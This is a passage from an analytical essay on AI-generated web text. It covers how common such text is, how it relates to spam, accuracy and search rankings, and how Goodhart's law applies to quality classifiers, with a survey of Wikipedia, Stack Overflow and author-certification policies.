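The two results are closer than they look. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which left out 42% of the pages in Common Crawl. Pew Research Center's methodology sets no minimum length. Pew also reports the share of pages flagged, without adjusting for AI pages the detector missed. If the short pages contain no AI text and Pew's sample includes pages that mix English with another language, Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply that about 16% of all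 pages with English contain AI text. A detector that caught 73% of those pages would flag about 12% of all pages with English, close to Pew's 10%.

Estimates are higher when researchers count only new pages, because pages from before ChatGPT are unlikely to contain AI text. In the same July crawl, Pew found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also estimated about 35%, for websites first archived in the first half of 2025.

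Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports an analysis by the marketing firm Graphite, which looked only at articles and found roughly equal numbers of AI-written and human-written ones since late 2024. Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025) gives the highest figure but uses the loosest definition, counting pages that contained any AI text.

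### AI text and spam

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole sites instead of single pages, looking for those whose informational text is mostly AI-written. It runs Binoculars on 15 pages from a site, summarises the spread of the scores in nine numbers and feeds these to a simple classifier. Using 15 pages per site instead of one reduced the share of mostly-AI sites it missed from 15.2% to 1.5%, and the share of other sites it wrongly flagged from 0.70% to 0.12%. Chakraborty and colleagues' theory predicts this benefit of pooling.

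He and Govindan found that 20.9% of sites that first appeared in their Common Crawl sample between January and July 2026 were mostly AI text. In 2025, they also searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions, and 13.6% of the sites in the results that they could classify were mostly AI text.

Both figures cover only sites with at least 15 substantial pages of English prose, about 9% of those sampled from Common Crawl. They are also probably too low. The classifier detected sites that the website builder Wix generated in 2025, but none of the 67 that Wix generated in September 2026. It also detected none of the sites written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram detected all 67 of the newer Wix sites, but using it for the whole study would have cost over 300 times as much.

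The table compares mostly-AI sites with other sites on features that could be related to spam. The first row covers only the Common Crawl sample, the last row covers only sites from Bing's results, and the other rows combine the two.

| Feature | Mostly-AI sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Clear financial incentive | 79.6% | 59.9% |
| Mainly affiliate content | 10% | 6% |
| Personal or organisational site | 2% | 20% |
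| Links for subscriptions or donations | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Advertising account shared with another site in the study | 17.3% | 8.8% |
| Older domain that had been unused or dormant | 33% | 6% |

The differences all make mostly-AI sites look more like spam. These sites more often have something to gain from a visit, and they do less to bring the reader back. He and Govindan conclude that they tend to make money from one-off visits. Many also use domains that once belonged to someone else. CGS.org, for example, was the site of the Center for Governmental Studies before it became a blog on subjects from weather to tattoos.

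Some of the sites are spam by almost any definition. One group of 18 shares an advertising account. Each covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributes every article to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they have published more than 290,000 posts. Another 32 sites carry no advertisements but link to customers of a Russian network that sells links meant to raise search rankings.

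A financial incentive is a poor measure of spam. Many of the sites with mostly AI-written text belong to plumbers, clinics and other businesses that offer a real service, and most of the other sites are commercial too. Among sites from Bing's results, the share with a financial incentive was similar whether or not AI had written most of the text.

Affiliate content is closer to spam, and it overlaps little with AI text. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 sites are mostly AI text and that the percentages in the table hold. About 20 of those 200 would be affiliate sites, as would about 51 of the other 800. A search engine that demoted every mostly-AI site would catch only 28% of the affiliate sites, and 90% of the sites it demoted would not be affiliate sites. These are not error rates for spam, because spam also includes content farms without affiliate links, and some affiliate sites are honest. Those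 rates can't be calculated from He and Govindan's data because they did not have anyone label the sites as spam.

Dolezal and colleagues tested two other features that matter for spam, using monthly samples of newly archived pages from August 2022 to May 2025. As the share of AI text increased, pages became more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47, *p* = 0.004). Text that repeats what is already available may add little for the reader, and adding little value is part of Google's definition of scaled content abuse. However, pages did not become more compressible (a correlation of −0.02), so the old spam filters that look for repeated phrases would probably not have detected the change.

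### AI text in search results

In He and Govindan's Bing results, mostly-AI sites ranked only slightly lower than other sites, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11. If AI text were mostly spam, and search engines already demoted spam effectively, AI pages would be rare near the top of the results.

The best recent figures for Google come from Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, including the AI detector it used. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) covers about 150,000 pages from the top ten results of 100,000 searches in June 2026. Pages with at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of first-place results and 11.7% of tenth-place results. In a separate sample of about 100,000 pages, Ahrefs found signs that Google had indexed 49% of the pages with the least AI text and 40% of those with the most.

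Law believes Google is responding to quality, which tends to fall as AI use rises. But the study did not measure originality, depth or accuracy, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages* points out. Links could explain the pattern equally well. Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on well-linked sites, which tend to rank higher, so AI pages would rank somewhat lower even if they were just as good.

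In Bevendorff and colleagues' study of product reviews, affiliate links showed the opposite pattern, becoming more common toward the top of the results. The two results come from different searches and years, so they are not directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that AI text and affiliate spam increase and decrease together.

AI search engines also cite AI-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* asked four of these engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran Pangram on 19,154 of the sources they cited. Pangram flagged about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. On 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, Pangram missed about 31%. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among the cited sources, the true figure would be about 23%.

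The audit did not check whether the sources were accurate, so these percentages do not show how many of the citations were bad. Some of the AI-generated sources were on government websites, including a US archive of medical papers.

### AI text and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread. Months with a higher share of AI text tended to have a slightly lower share of false claims (correlation −0.19), but a correlation at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if there were no real relationship (*p* = 0.27).

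To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini extract up to five factual claims from each page's longest paragraph. Fifty people recruited online each checked claims from five pages, searching for evidence and labelling each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. That makes at most 1,250 checks, or about 38 for each of the 33 monthly samples if they were spread evenly.

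Thirty-eight checks a month are too few to detect anything except a very large effect. Suppose that 5% of claims on human pages are false and 10% on AI pages. As the share of AI pages rose from zero to 35%, the overall share of false claims would rise only from 5% to 6.75%, while chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by almost four percentage points. A study like this would find a statistically significant correlation only about one time in ten.

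The measure may also have missed some errors because it counted only refuted claims as false. An invented product test that left no trace online would probably have counted as lacking evidence. One paragraph may not represent a long page, and monthly averages can reflect other changes on the web during those years. The result is therefore good evidence against a sudden, large rise in false claims, but it provides little evidence about whether a typical AI page is less accurate than a typical human one.

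In one direct comparison, newspaper articles labelled AI-generated were much more likely to contain hallucinated claims than those labelled human-written. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* ran Pangram on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI use in 9.1% of them. The researchers then examined 100 articles with each label and found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones.

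The difference is far too large to be chance, but AI may not be the only cause. AI was used in 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones, and smaller newspapers may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. The researchers did not compare AI and human articles from the same newspapers. The articles also date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

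The two studies are compatible. If every article made 20 independent claims, the newspaper results would mean that about 2.6% of claims in AI articles and 0.3% in human ones were false. On a web where 35% of new pages were AI-written, about 1.1% of all claims would be false. At that rate, Dolezal and colleagues' checkers would have found fewer than one false claim a month, and the roughly tenfold difference between AI and human pages would have been almost impossible to detect.

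AI origin is not a good test of accuracy, even with a difference this large. Of every 10,000 articles in the newspaper study, Pangram labelled about 524 AI-generated, 9,085 human-written and the rest mixed. At the measured rates, about 215 of the AI articles and 454 of the human articles would contain a hallucinated claim. Leaving aside the mixed articles, a search engine that demoted the AI articles would catch about a third of the articles with hallucinated claims, and 59% of the articles it demoted would contain none.

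### What researchers have not measured

The four properties form six pairs, and the evidence about them is very uneven.

| Pair | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Origin and spam | Positive but loose association, measured through features such as shared advertising accounts |
| Origin and accuracy | Strong association in newspaper articles, with too few checks to tell for the web as a whole |
| Origin and language quality | Strong association in 2020, when machine text was often incoherent, but no comparable test on today's web |
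| Language quality and spam | Moderate association in 2020, between human ratings and an email spam classifier's scores on about 100 pages |
| Accuracy and spam | No direct measurement |
| Language quality and accuracy | No measurement on a random sample of web pages |

The lack of a figure for how much spam is inaccurate matters most to the proposal, because a detector of accurate pages can remove only inaccurate spam. Bevendorff and colleagues sorted review sites into spam and other categories without checking the sites' claims. The newspaper study checked claims but did not assess whether any of the articles were spam.

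Researchers could measure all six pairs by having people judge the four properties on the same random sample of pages. Origin would be the hardest to establish, since most pages have no record of how they were written. Checking facts would take less work than one might expect. Dolezal and colleagues' checkers took an average of 41 minutes for five pages. At that pace, checking each of 5,000 pages once would take about 690 hours.

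## The argument for one detector, tested premise by premise

The case for a single detector depends on four premises:

1. Spam and bad AI text do the same harm.
2. The harm lies in the content of each page.
3. A classifier can measure the harmful property at a bearable cost.
4. The classifier still works once writers aim at it.

If all four premises hold, a search engine can rank pages by one score, regardless of who wrote them or why. Some hold better for a search engine than for a site where volunteers check what strangers submit.

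### Whether spam and bad AI text do the same harm

For someone searching the web, a false claim that boiling water removes lead is as dangerous when a staff writer makes it as when a chatbot does.

But even true content can harm people other than searchers. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes software projects whose volunteers review code and bug reports from strangers. A contributor can generate a report with little effort, but an expert has to spend time checking it. Even an AI-assisted report of a real bug can take too much of that time if it is long, convoluted and repetitive.

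Volume alone can overwhelm the people who check content. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that a community can keep filtering only while the effort needed to check one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within its capacity. If a forum's volunteers have 50 hours a week and need ten minutes per post, they can check 300 posts a week. If 1,000 arrive, 700 go unchecked, and nobody knows whether those posts are correct, even if all of them are.

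Copying harms whoever did the original work. If a reviewer spends a month testing pushchairs and a hundred sites paraphrase her results, their pages may all be accurate, but she may lose the visitors who would have paid for her next test.

Some people also value human writing for its own sake. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, quotes an influential editor, Barkeep49, as saying it was "important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans". *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) acknowledges that AI has produced some groundbreaking contributions, but warns that floods of AI submissions have "dire" effects on the motivation of participants in shared projects. If those participants give up, readers lose pages that nobody else would have written, and scoring the remaining pages would not reveal the loss.

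A defender of the single detector can answer that mass production and copying are older than language models. Content farms paid people to write pages in bulk, and article spinners reworded other people's work. Spam and AI text therefore share these harms, which supports the premise. But a detector of accurate, well-written pages would still let through large numbers of accurate copies. The loss of human voices is more specific to AI, and a search engine could reasonably care about it more for travel stories than for instructions on choosing a water filter.

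### Harm that no single page contains

People read one page at a time, so they naturally look for the harm in individual pages. Many bad pages are indeed harmful on their own. The generated list of filters would mislead readers even if its owner had never published anything else.

However, a search returns a set of pages. Suppose all ten results for a query about lead are accurate, clear copies of the health department's page. A reader who didn't understand the first will get no help from the other nine, and a reader who opens several to check a surprising claim will think several sources agree when there is only one. Replacing any nine of the pages with different good ones would solve the problem, so the harm can't lie in the text of a particular page.

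The obvious fix is to give the classifier information about other pages, such as how many near-copies exist and which came first. This can work, and Google's grouping of video channels relies on a similar idea. But two pages with identical words would then get different scores, and a page's score could change without anyone editing it. The system would be better, but it would no longer judge each page by its content alone.

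### Whether a classifier can measure quality cheaply enough

Small classifiers can already score billions of pages, and language models keep getting better and cheaper. These trends make the third premise more plausible, but they don't guarantee that it will come true.

So far, each candidate measures only part of what the proposal needs. In 2020, AI-text detectors' scores correlated with language quality, but mainly because machine text was often incoherent. Claim checkers accept many unsupported claims and reject some true ones. The decisive evidence of spam is often outside the page itself. Across the web, AI text is only loosely associated with spam, and its association with inaccuracy is poorly measured.

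It is also unclear how much improved models would help, because spammers can use them too. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), Ma uses the term "generation-verification asymmetry" for when the effort of producing one more contribution falls faster than the effort of assessing it. Ma gives two reasons why stronger AI alone may not remove this asymmetry. People who gain from plausible but unreliable work can keep using less reliable systems, however good the best ones become. A better generator also lets one person produce many more documents, and someone still has to apply even a better checker to each of them.

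Ma's argument is about scientific papers. It is weaker for a search engine, which can reuse its verdicts on common claims and has much more money than a forum's volunteers. Checking a million generated spam pages with the cheapest claim checker would cost a search engine only about $20,000. The premise is plausible for rough checks of common claims, but not for the most accurate checks, which cost about a thousand times as much.

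Ma proposes to reduce the work of checking a paper by having authors also submit a "blueprint", a map of the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions that shows which of them support or contradict each other. The author would make the map once, and every later checker would save time. The idea comes from mathematics, where people split a long theorem into small pieces that they can check separately. Ma has built a prototype for research projects. A water utility could similarly link each claim in its guide to a laboratory result. But a marketer could have a language model draw up an equally neat map of invented tests, so someone would still have to check the evidence.

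### Goodhart's law

The fourth premise is about what happens after a search engine starts using the detector. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns usually break down when people start using them "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

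*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways this can happen, identified by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four can occur in search. In the regressional form, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so a search engine that picks the best-written pages will also pick some that are well written and wrong. In the extremal form, the measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values. For example, longer reviews may tend to be more thorough, but the longest may be mostly padding. In the causal form, raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Useful pages attract links, but buying links doesn't make a page useful. Only the adversarial form requires someone to game the measure.

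El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how badly a measure fails depends on the "tail" of its discrepancy from the goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Suppose a page's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A page that scores six points above average will then be about three points above average in quality, so choosing high scores still helps. But if a trick adds 50 points to the scores of a few pages, those pages will fill the top of the ranking, and their quality may be no better than average.

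El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Search could suffer from the strong form if site owners diverted money from testing products to paying for tricks. Search is also unusually exposed to large discrepancies between the measure and the goal, because people mostly see the few highest-scoring pages.

Spammers have a long record of adapting. Scientific American's *Spam*, an excerpt from a history of the subject, describes how email spammers responded to better filters with "litspam", which mixed in scraps of literature to confuse word-counting filters. Spammers also found much cheaper ways to send messages. If a filter lets through one message in a hundred instead of one in two, a spammer can reach as many people as before by sending fifty times as many messages.

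### A toy model of faking

A toy model can show when faking pays. Suppose a search engine scores each page by the formula

score = substance + *w* × appearance.

Substance is whatever makes the page useful, such as a real product test. Appearance is anything that only looks like substance, such as a confident tone or an invented expert. The classifier wrongly awards *w* points for each point of appearance. A point of substance costs the site owner $5, and a point of appearance costs $0.10.

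Raising the score by one point costs $5 through substance and $0.10/*w* through appearance, so faking is cheaper whenever *w* is above 0.02. Honest work would be cheaper only if appearance had almost no effect on the classifier's score.

If AI cuts the cost of real substance to $0.50 per point, honest work is cheaper as long as *w* is below 0.2. The search engine can then manage with a much worse classifier.

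| Cost of a point of substance | *w* | Cost of a score point through appearance | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 0.5 | $0.20 | Faking |
| $5.00 | 0.05 | $2.00 | Faking |
| $5.00 | 0.01 | $10.00 | Substance |
| $0.50 | 0.5 | $0.20 | Faking |
| $0.50 | 0.05 | $2.00 | Substance |

The threshold is the cost of appearance divided by the cost of substance. If AI also cuts the cost of appearance, from $0.10 to $0.01, the threshold falls back from 0.2 to 0.02 and the advantage disappears. Which cost falls faster probably depends on the subject. A language model can make it much cheaper to explain well-known facts about lead in tap water. It does much less to reduce the cost of testing ten pushchairs on cobblestones for three weeks, but it makes faking a report of that test almost free.

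The spammer can also give up. Suppose a page needs ten points to rank well and earns $30 if it does. If substance costs $5 a point and *w* is 0.01, an honest page costs $50 and a fake one $100, so neither is worth making. If substance drops to $0.50 a point, the honest page costs $5 and the spammer has a reason to make it.

A search engine cannot simply set *w* to a low value, because *w* describes the classifier's mistakes. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment, rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style raised their scores for educational value, which suggests that *w* is above zero for the filters they tested. A search engine also cannot rely on keeping the formula secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, note that the decisions made with a scoring rule tend to reveal information about it.

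The relative effort of improvement and manipulation also matters in more detailed models. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people choose between improving and manipulating their results. When improvement takes little effort, many choose it, and when it takes a great deal, everyone who acts chooses manipulation. Moving the pass mark changes what particular people choose, but not which of these patterns occurs. Even when improvement takes little effort, people close to the pass mark prefer to risk manipulation.

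Time can make honest work more attractive. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers people who face repeated assessments and keep some of their earlier improvement. It proves that they will never choose to improve if

(1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺ > *c*⁻,

where *c*⁺ is the cost of improvement, *c*⁻ is the cost of gaming, and *β* and *γ* are numbers below 1 that reflect how much people care about the future and how much of an improvement lasts. If *βγ* is 0.5, a $5 improvement has an effective cost of only $2.50. Suppose *w* is 0.03, so that a score point costs $3.33 through appearance. Faking would win if the page faced a single assessment, but over a longer period a well-designed classifier might make substance worthwhile. This should help with guides that stay useful for years more than with pages about this week's discounts.

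### When spam bots write helpful comments

xkcd's *Constructive*, a comic strip from 2010, takes the fourth premise to its limit. Spammers are using AI to get past captchas, the tests that websites use to keep bots out, so a character has built a new one. It asks users to rate other people's comments as constructive or not, and then to write comments of their own for others to rate. His friend asks what he will do when spammers train their bots to write constructive and helpful comments. He replies, with an expletive, that his mission will have been accomplished.

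In the toy model, his filter has a *w* of zero, so the only way to pass is to provide substance. The filter has succeeded if a bot's comments are true and useful and the bot does nothing else. Suppose a company's bot correctly answers questions about lead on a home repair forum and openly mentions the company's lead filter where relevant. Readers get good answers and the company gets some goodwill. Removing the comments because a bot wrote them would make the forum worse.

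A filter that accepts helpful comments has not solved spam if those comments are a way to gain trust. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a thread on the Python programming language's forum, a participant worried that bots could use AI answers to build a reputation and send spam later. In a similar case from the same thread, the moderators permanently banned the user whose AI-generated answer had started the discussion, because the user went on to post old questions copied from another site, with links to a site they were promoting. A classifier that judged only the first answer could not have predicted this.

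Comments that only seem helpful are also a failure. A bot might pose as a mother and invent a story that her daughter's blood lead level fell after she installed a certain filter. Other users could find this very useful, and none of them could check it. The ratings are also vulnerable, since a spammer with enough accounts can have bots praise each other's comments. Even good comments become a problem if there are so many that people can no longer find each other. In a support group for new parents, excellent advice from a bot may not be what members want, because they came to talk to other parents.

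Randall Munroe, who drew the comic, had already learned that a filter works only with help from people. xkcd (2008) describes a real program that moderated his chat channel and could remove anyone who repeated a line already written there. Users could get around it by adding random letters. Munroe accepted that it had "plenty of holes if you're acting in bad faith", and people who kept exploiting them were banned manually. The program worked because most of the channel's users wanted a good conversation, whereas a search engine deals with many site owners who want only traffic.

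In the hover text of *Constructive*, the speaker also worries about people who can't join because they are terrible at writing helpful comments, then realises that keeping them out is no loss. But keeping some people out would be a loss. Hasty raters might reject the forum answer about lead for its broken English, even though it was correct and useful.

### Rules that restrict AI text

The comic's character judges content regardless of where it came from. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, have rejected this approach, at least for now.

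On November 24, 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On March 20, 2026, editors extended the ban to generating or rewriting any article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content, and they may use one for translation. German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

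The volume of work was an important reason. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an account of editors "being overwhelmed" by reports about AI text. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March rule, told Adair that an AI agent can work 24 hours a day and cause much more disruption than a human editor. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages.

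Checking an article can be slow even when it looks well sourced, because an editor has to find and read a source to tell whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education, which trains new editors, focused its spot checks on whether citations were real. Wiki Education found that AI text often cited real sources that didn't support its claims.

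Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) makes the argument about effort most directly. AI answers are very easy to produce and look as if they might be good, but an expert often has to read one in detail to find out that it is wrong. Thousands of these answers had overwhelmed the volunteers. The site therefore bans all AI-generated posts, including a person's own answer that AI has reworded. Moderators deal with users instead of individual posts, and may act "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

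Part of this argument is out of date. Moderators first posted the ban on December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT's announcement, and the policy still says that AI answers are correct too rarely. Models have improved a lot since then. The time it takes to check answers is a more durable reason for the ban, but it also changes as models improve. An expert has to read three or four answers to find a bad one if 30% are wrong, and about 50 if only 2% are wrong. Each error then takes longer to find, but there are far fewer of them. Once AI answers contain fewer errors than human ones, the same argument would support checking the human answers first.

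Stack Overflow has another reason to ban AI answers, which gets stronger as AI improves. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* quotes the site's help page as saying that someone who wanted an AI answer may already have asked an AI. If so, readers lose little from the ban because they can get the same text elsewhere, while human answers may offer something a chatbot can't.

These rules still depend on someone recognising AI text. All of a user's posts give a moderator more evidence than a single post does, which partly justifies acting against users rather than individual posts. Wikipedia also uses a method that does not rely on style. Since September 24, 2026, its visual editor has warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata. Careful users can avoid the warning, but many people who paste AI text are not trying to hide it.

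A search engine has less reason to adopt such a rule. It does not ask volunteers to check every page, and demoting all AI text would deprive readers of the utility's accurate guide while leaving the magazine's false advice in place. Restricting AI text makes most sense on sites where expert time is scarce and readers already have easy access to AI answers.

### Verifying human authors

A third position is to identify human authors instead of detecting AI text. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, runs a scheme for books called *Human Authored Certification*, in which an author can certify that a person wrote the text. The scheme allows very small amounts of AI text, such as corrections from a spelling and grammar checker or an AI-generated index. Members pay nothing, while others pay $10 per title and have to verify their identity.

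The identity check confirms who is making the promise but not how that person wrote the book. Its value comes mainly from accountability. All authors must sign a licence agreement to use the certification mark, so someone who lies risks their reputation under their real name. The Authors Guild normally limits authors to ten titles a year, which prevents one person from certifying thousands of generated books. Publishers can also license the mark for batches of titles once the Guild approves them.

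Other certifiers try to check the writing itself. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes plans for Authortegrity, a service that would combine AI text analysis with human verification. It would certify a book if at least 50% of its content was human-created. Two books labeled "human-authored" could therefore include one with a few AI spelling corrections and another that was half AI-generated.

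Certification could help readers who want human writing, and a search engine could let them filter for certified pages, but it would be a poor general signal of quality. The magazine's writer could honestly certify her false article about lead, while the utility could not certify its accurate guide. A search engine that demoted uncertified pages would also demote many good ones whose authors had never heard of the scheme, could not afford it for hundreds of short pages, or needed to stay anonymous.

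### One system with separate scores

A weaker version of the proposal keeps one system but gives every page separate scores for origin, language quality, accuracy and spam. The search engine then decides how to use each score. The table shows what this would change for two of the five pages about lead, using invented scores from 0 to 1. The accuracy score estimates the chance that a page makes no dangerous false claim, and the spam score estimates the chance that it is not spam.

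| Score | Magazine article | Copied health page | Evidence the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human origin | 0.95 | 0.95 | The wording or a watermark |
| Language quality | 0.95 | 0.95 | The page's text |
| Accuracy | 0.10 | 0.97 | Outside evidence about the claims |
| Not spam | 0.95 | 0.05 | Other pages, links and affiliate codes |
| Average without origin | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |

The separate scores show what is wrong with each page, but averaging them hides it. Suppose the system is less sure about the forum answer and gives it 0.5 for language quality and 0.7 for both accuracy and spam. Its average is 0.63, lower than the averages of both bad pages. If the search engine ranked pages by their lowest score instead, the forum answer would come first with 0.5, ahead of the magazine article with 0.10 and the copied page with 0.05.

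Separate scores also allow different responses. The search engine could tell the magazine which claim is wrong and restore the article's rank after a correction. It could show the health department's original instead of the copied page. A site like Stack Overflow could use the origin score to enforce its ban, while the search engine ignored that score.

Using several scores can also make faking harder. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, a unit of effort spent studying raises a student's test and homework scores by two points each. The same effort spent cheating on the test raises only the test score, by three points, and looking up homework answers raises only the homework score, also by three. A student graded only on the test would therefore gain most by cheating. If the two scores are added with equal weight, studying earns four points and either shortcut earns three, so the student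 studies. But if the test counted three times as much as the homework, studying would earn eight points and cheating on the test nine, so the student would cheat.

Testing water filters for an honest guide can make the page both more accurate and less like spam. A marketer who has to fake each score separately may find that too much work. Copying is an exception because it earns high scores for language quality and accuracy with almost no effort, so the system can catch it only through the spam score.

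The system would still be affected by errors in each score. If each of the three scores wrongly fails 2% of good pages and the errors are independent, using the lowest score would demote about 6% of good pages. The search engine could reduce this harm by checking low-scoring pages more closely before demoting them, for example by running a more resource-intensive claim check on a page about lead.
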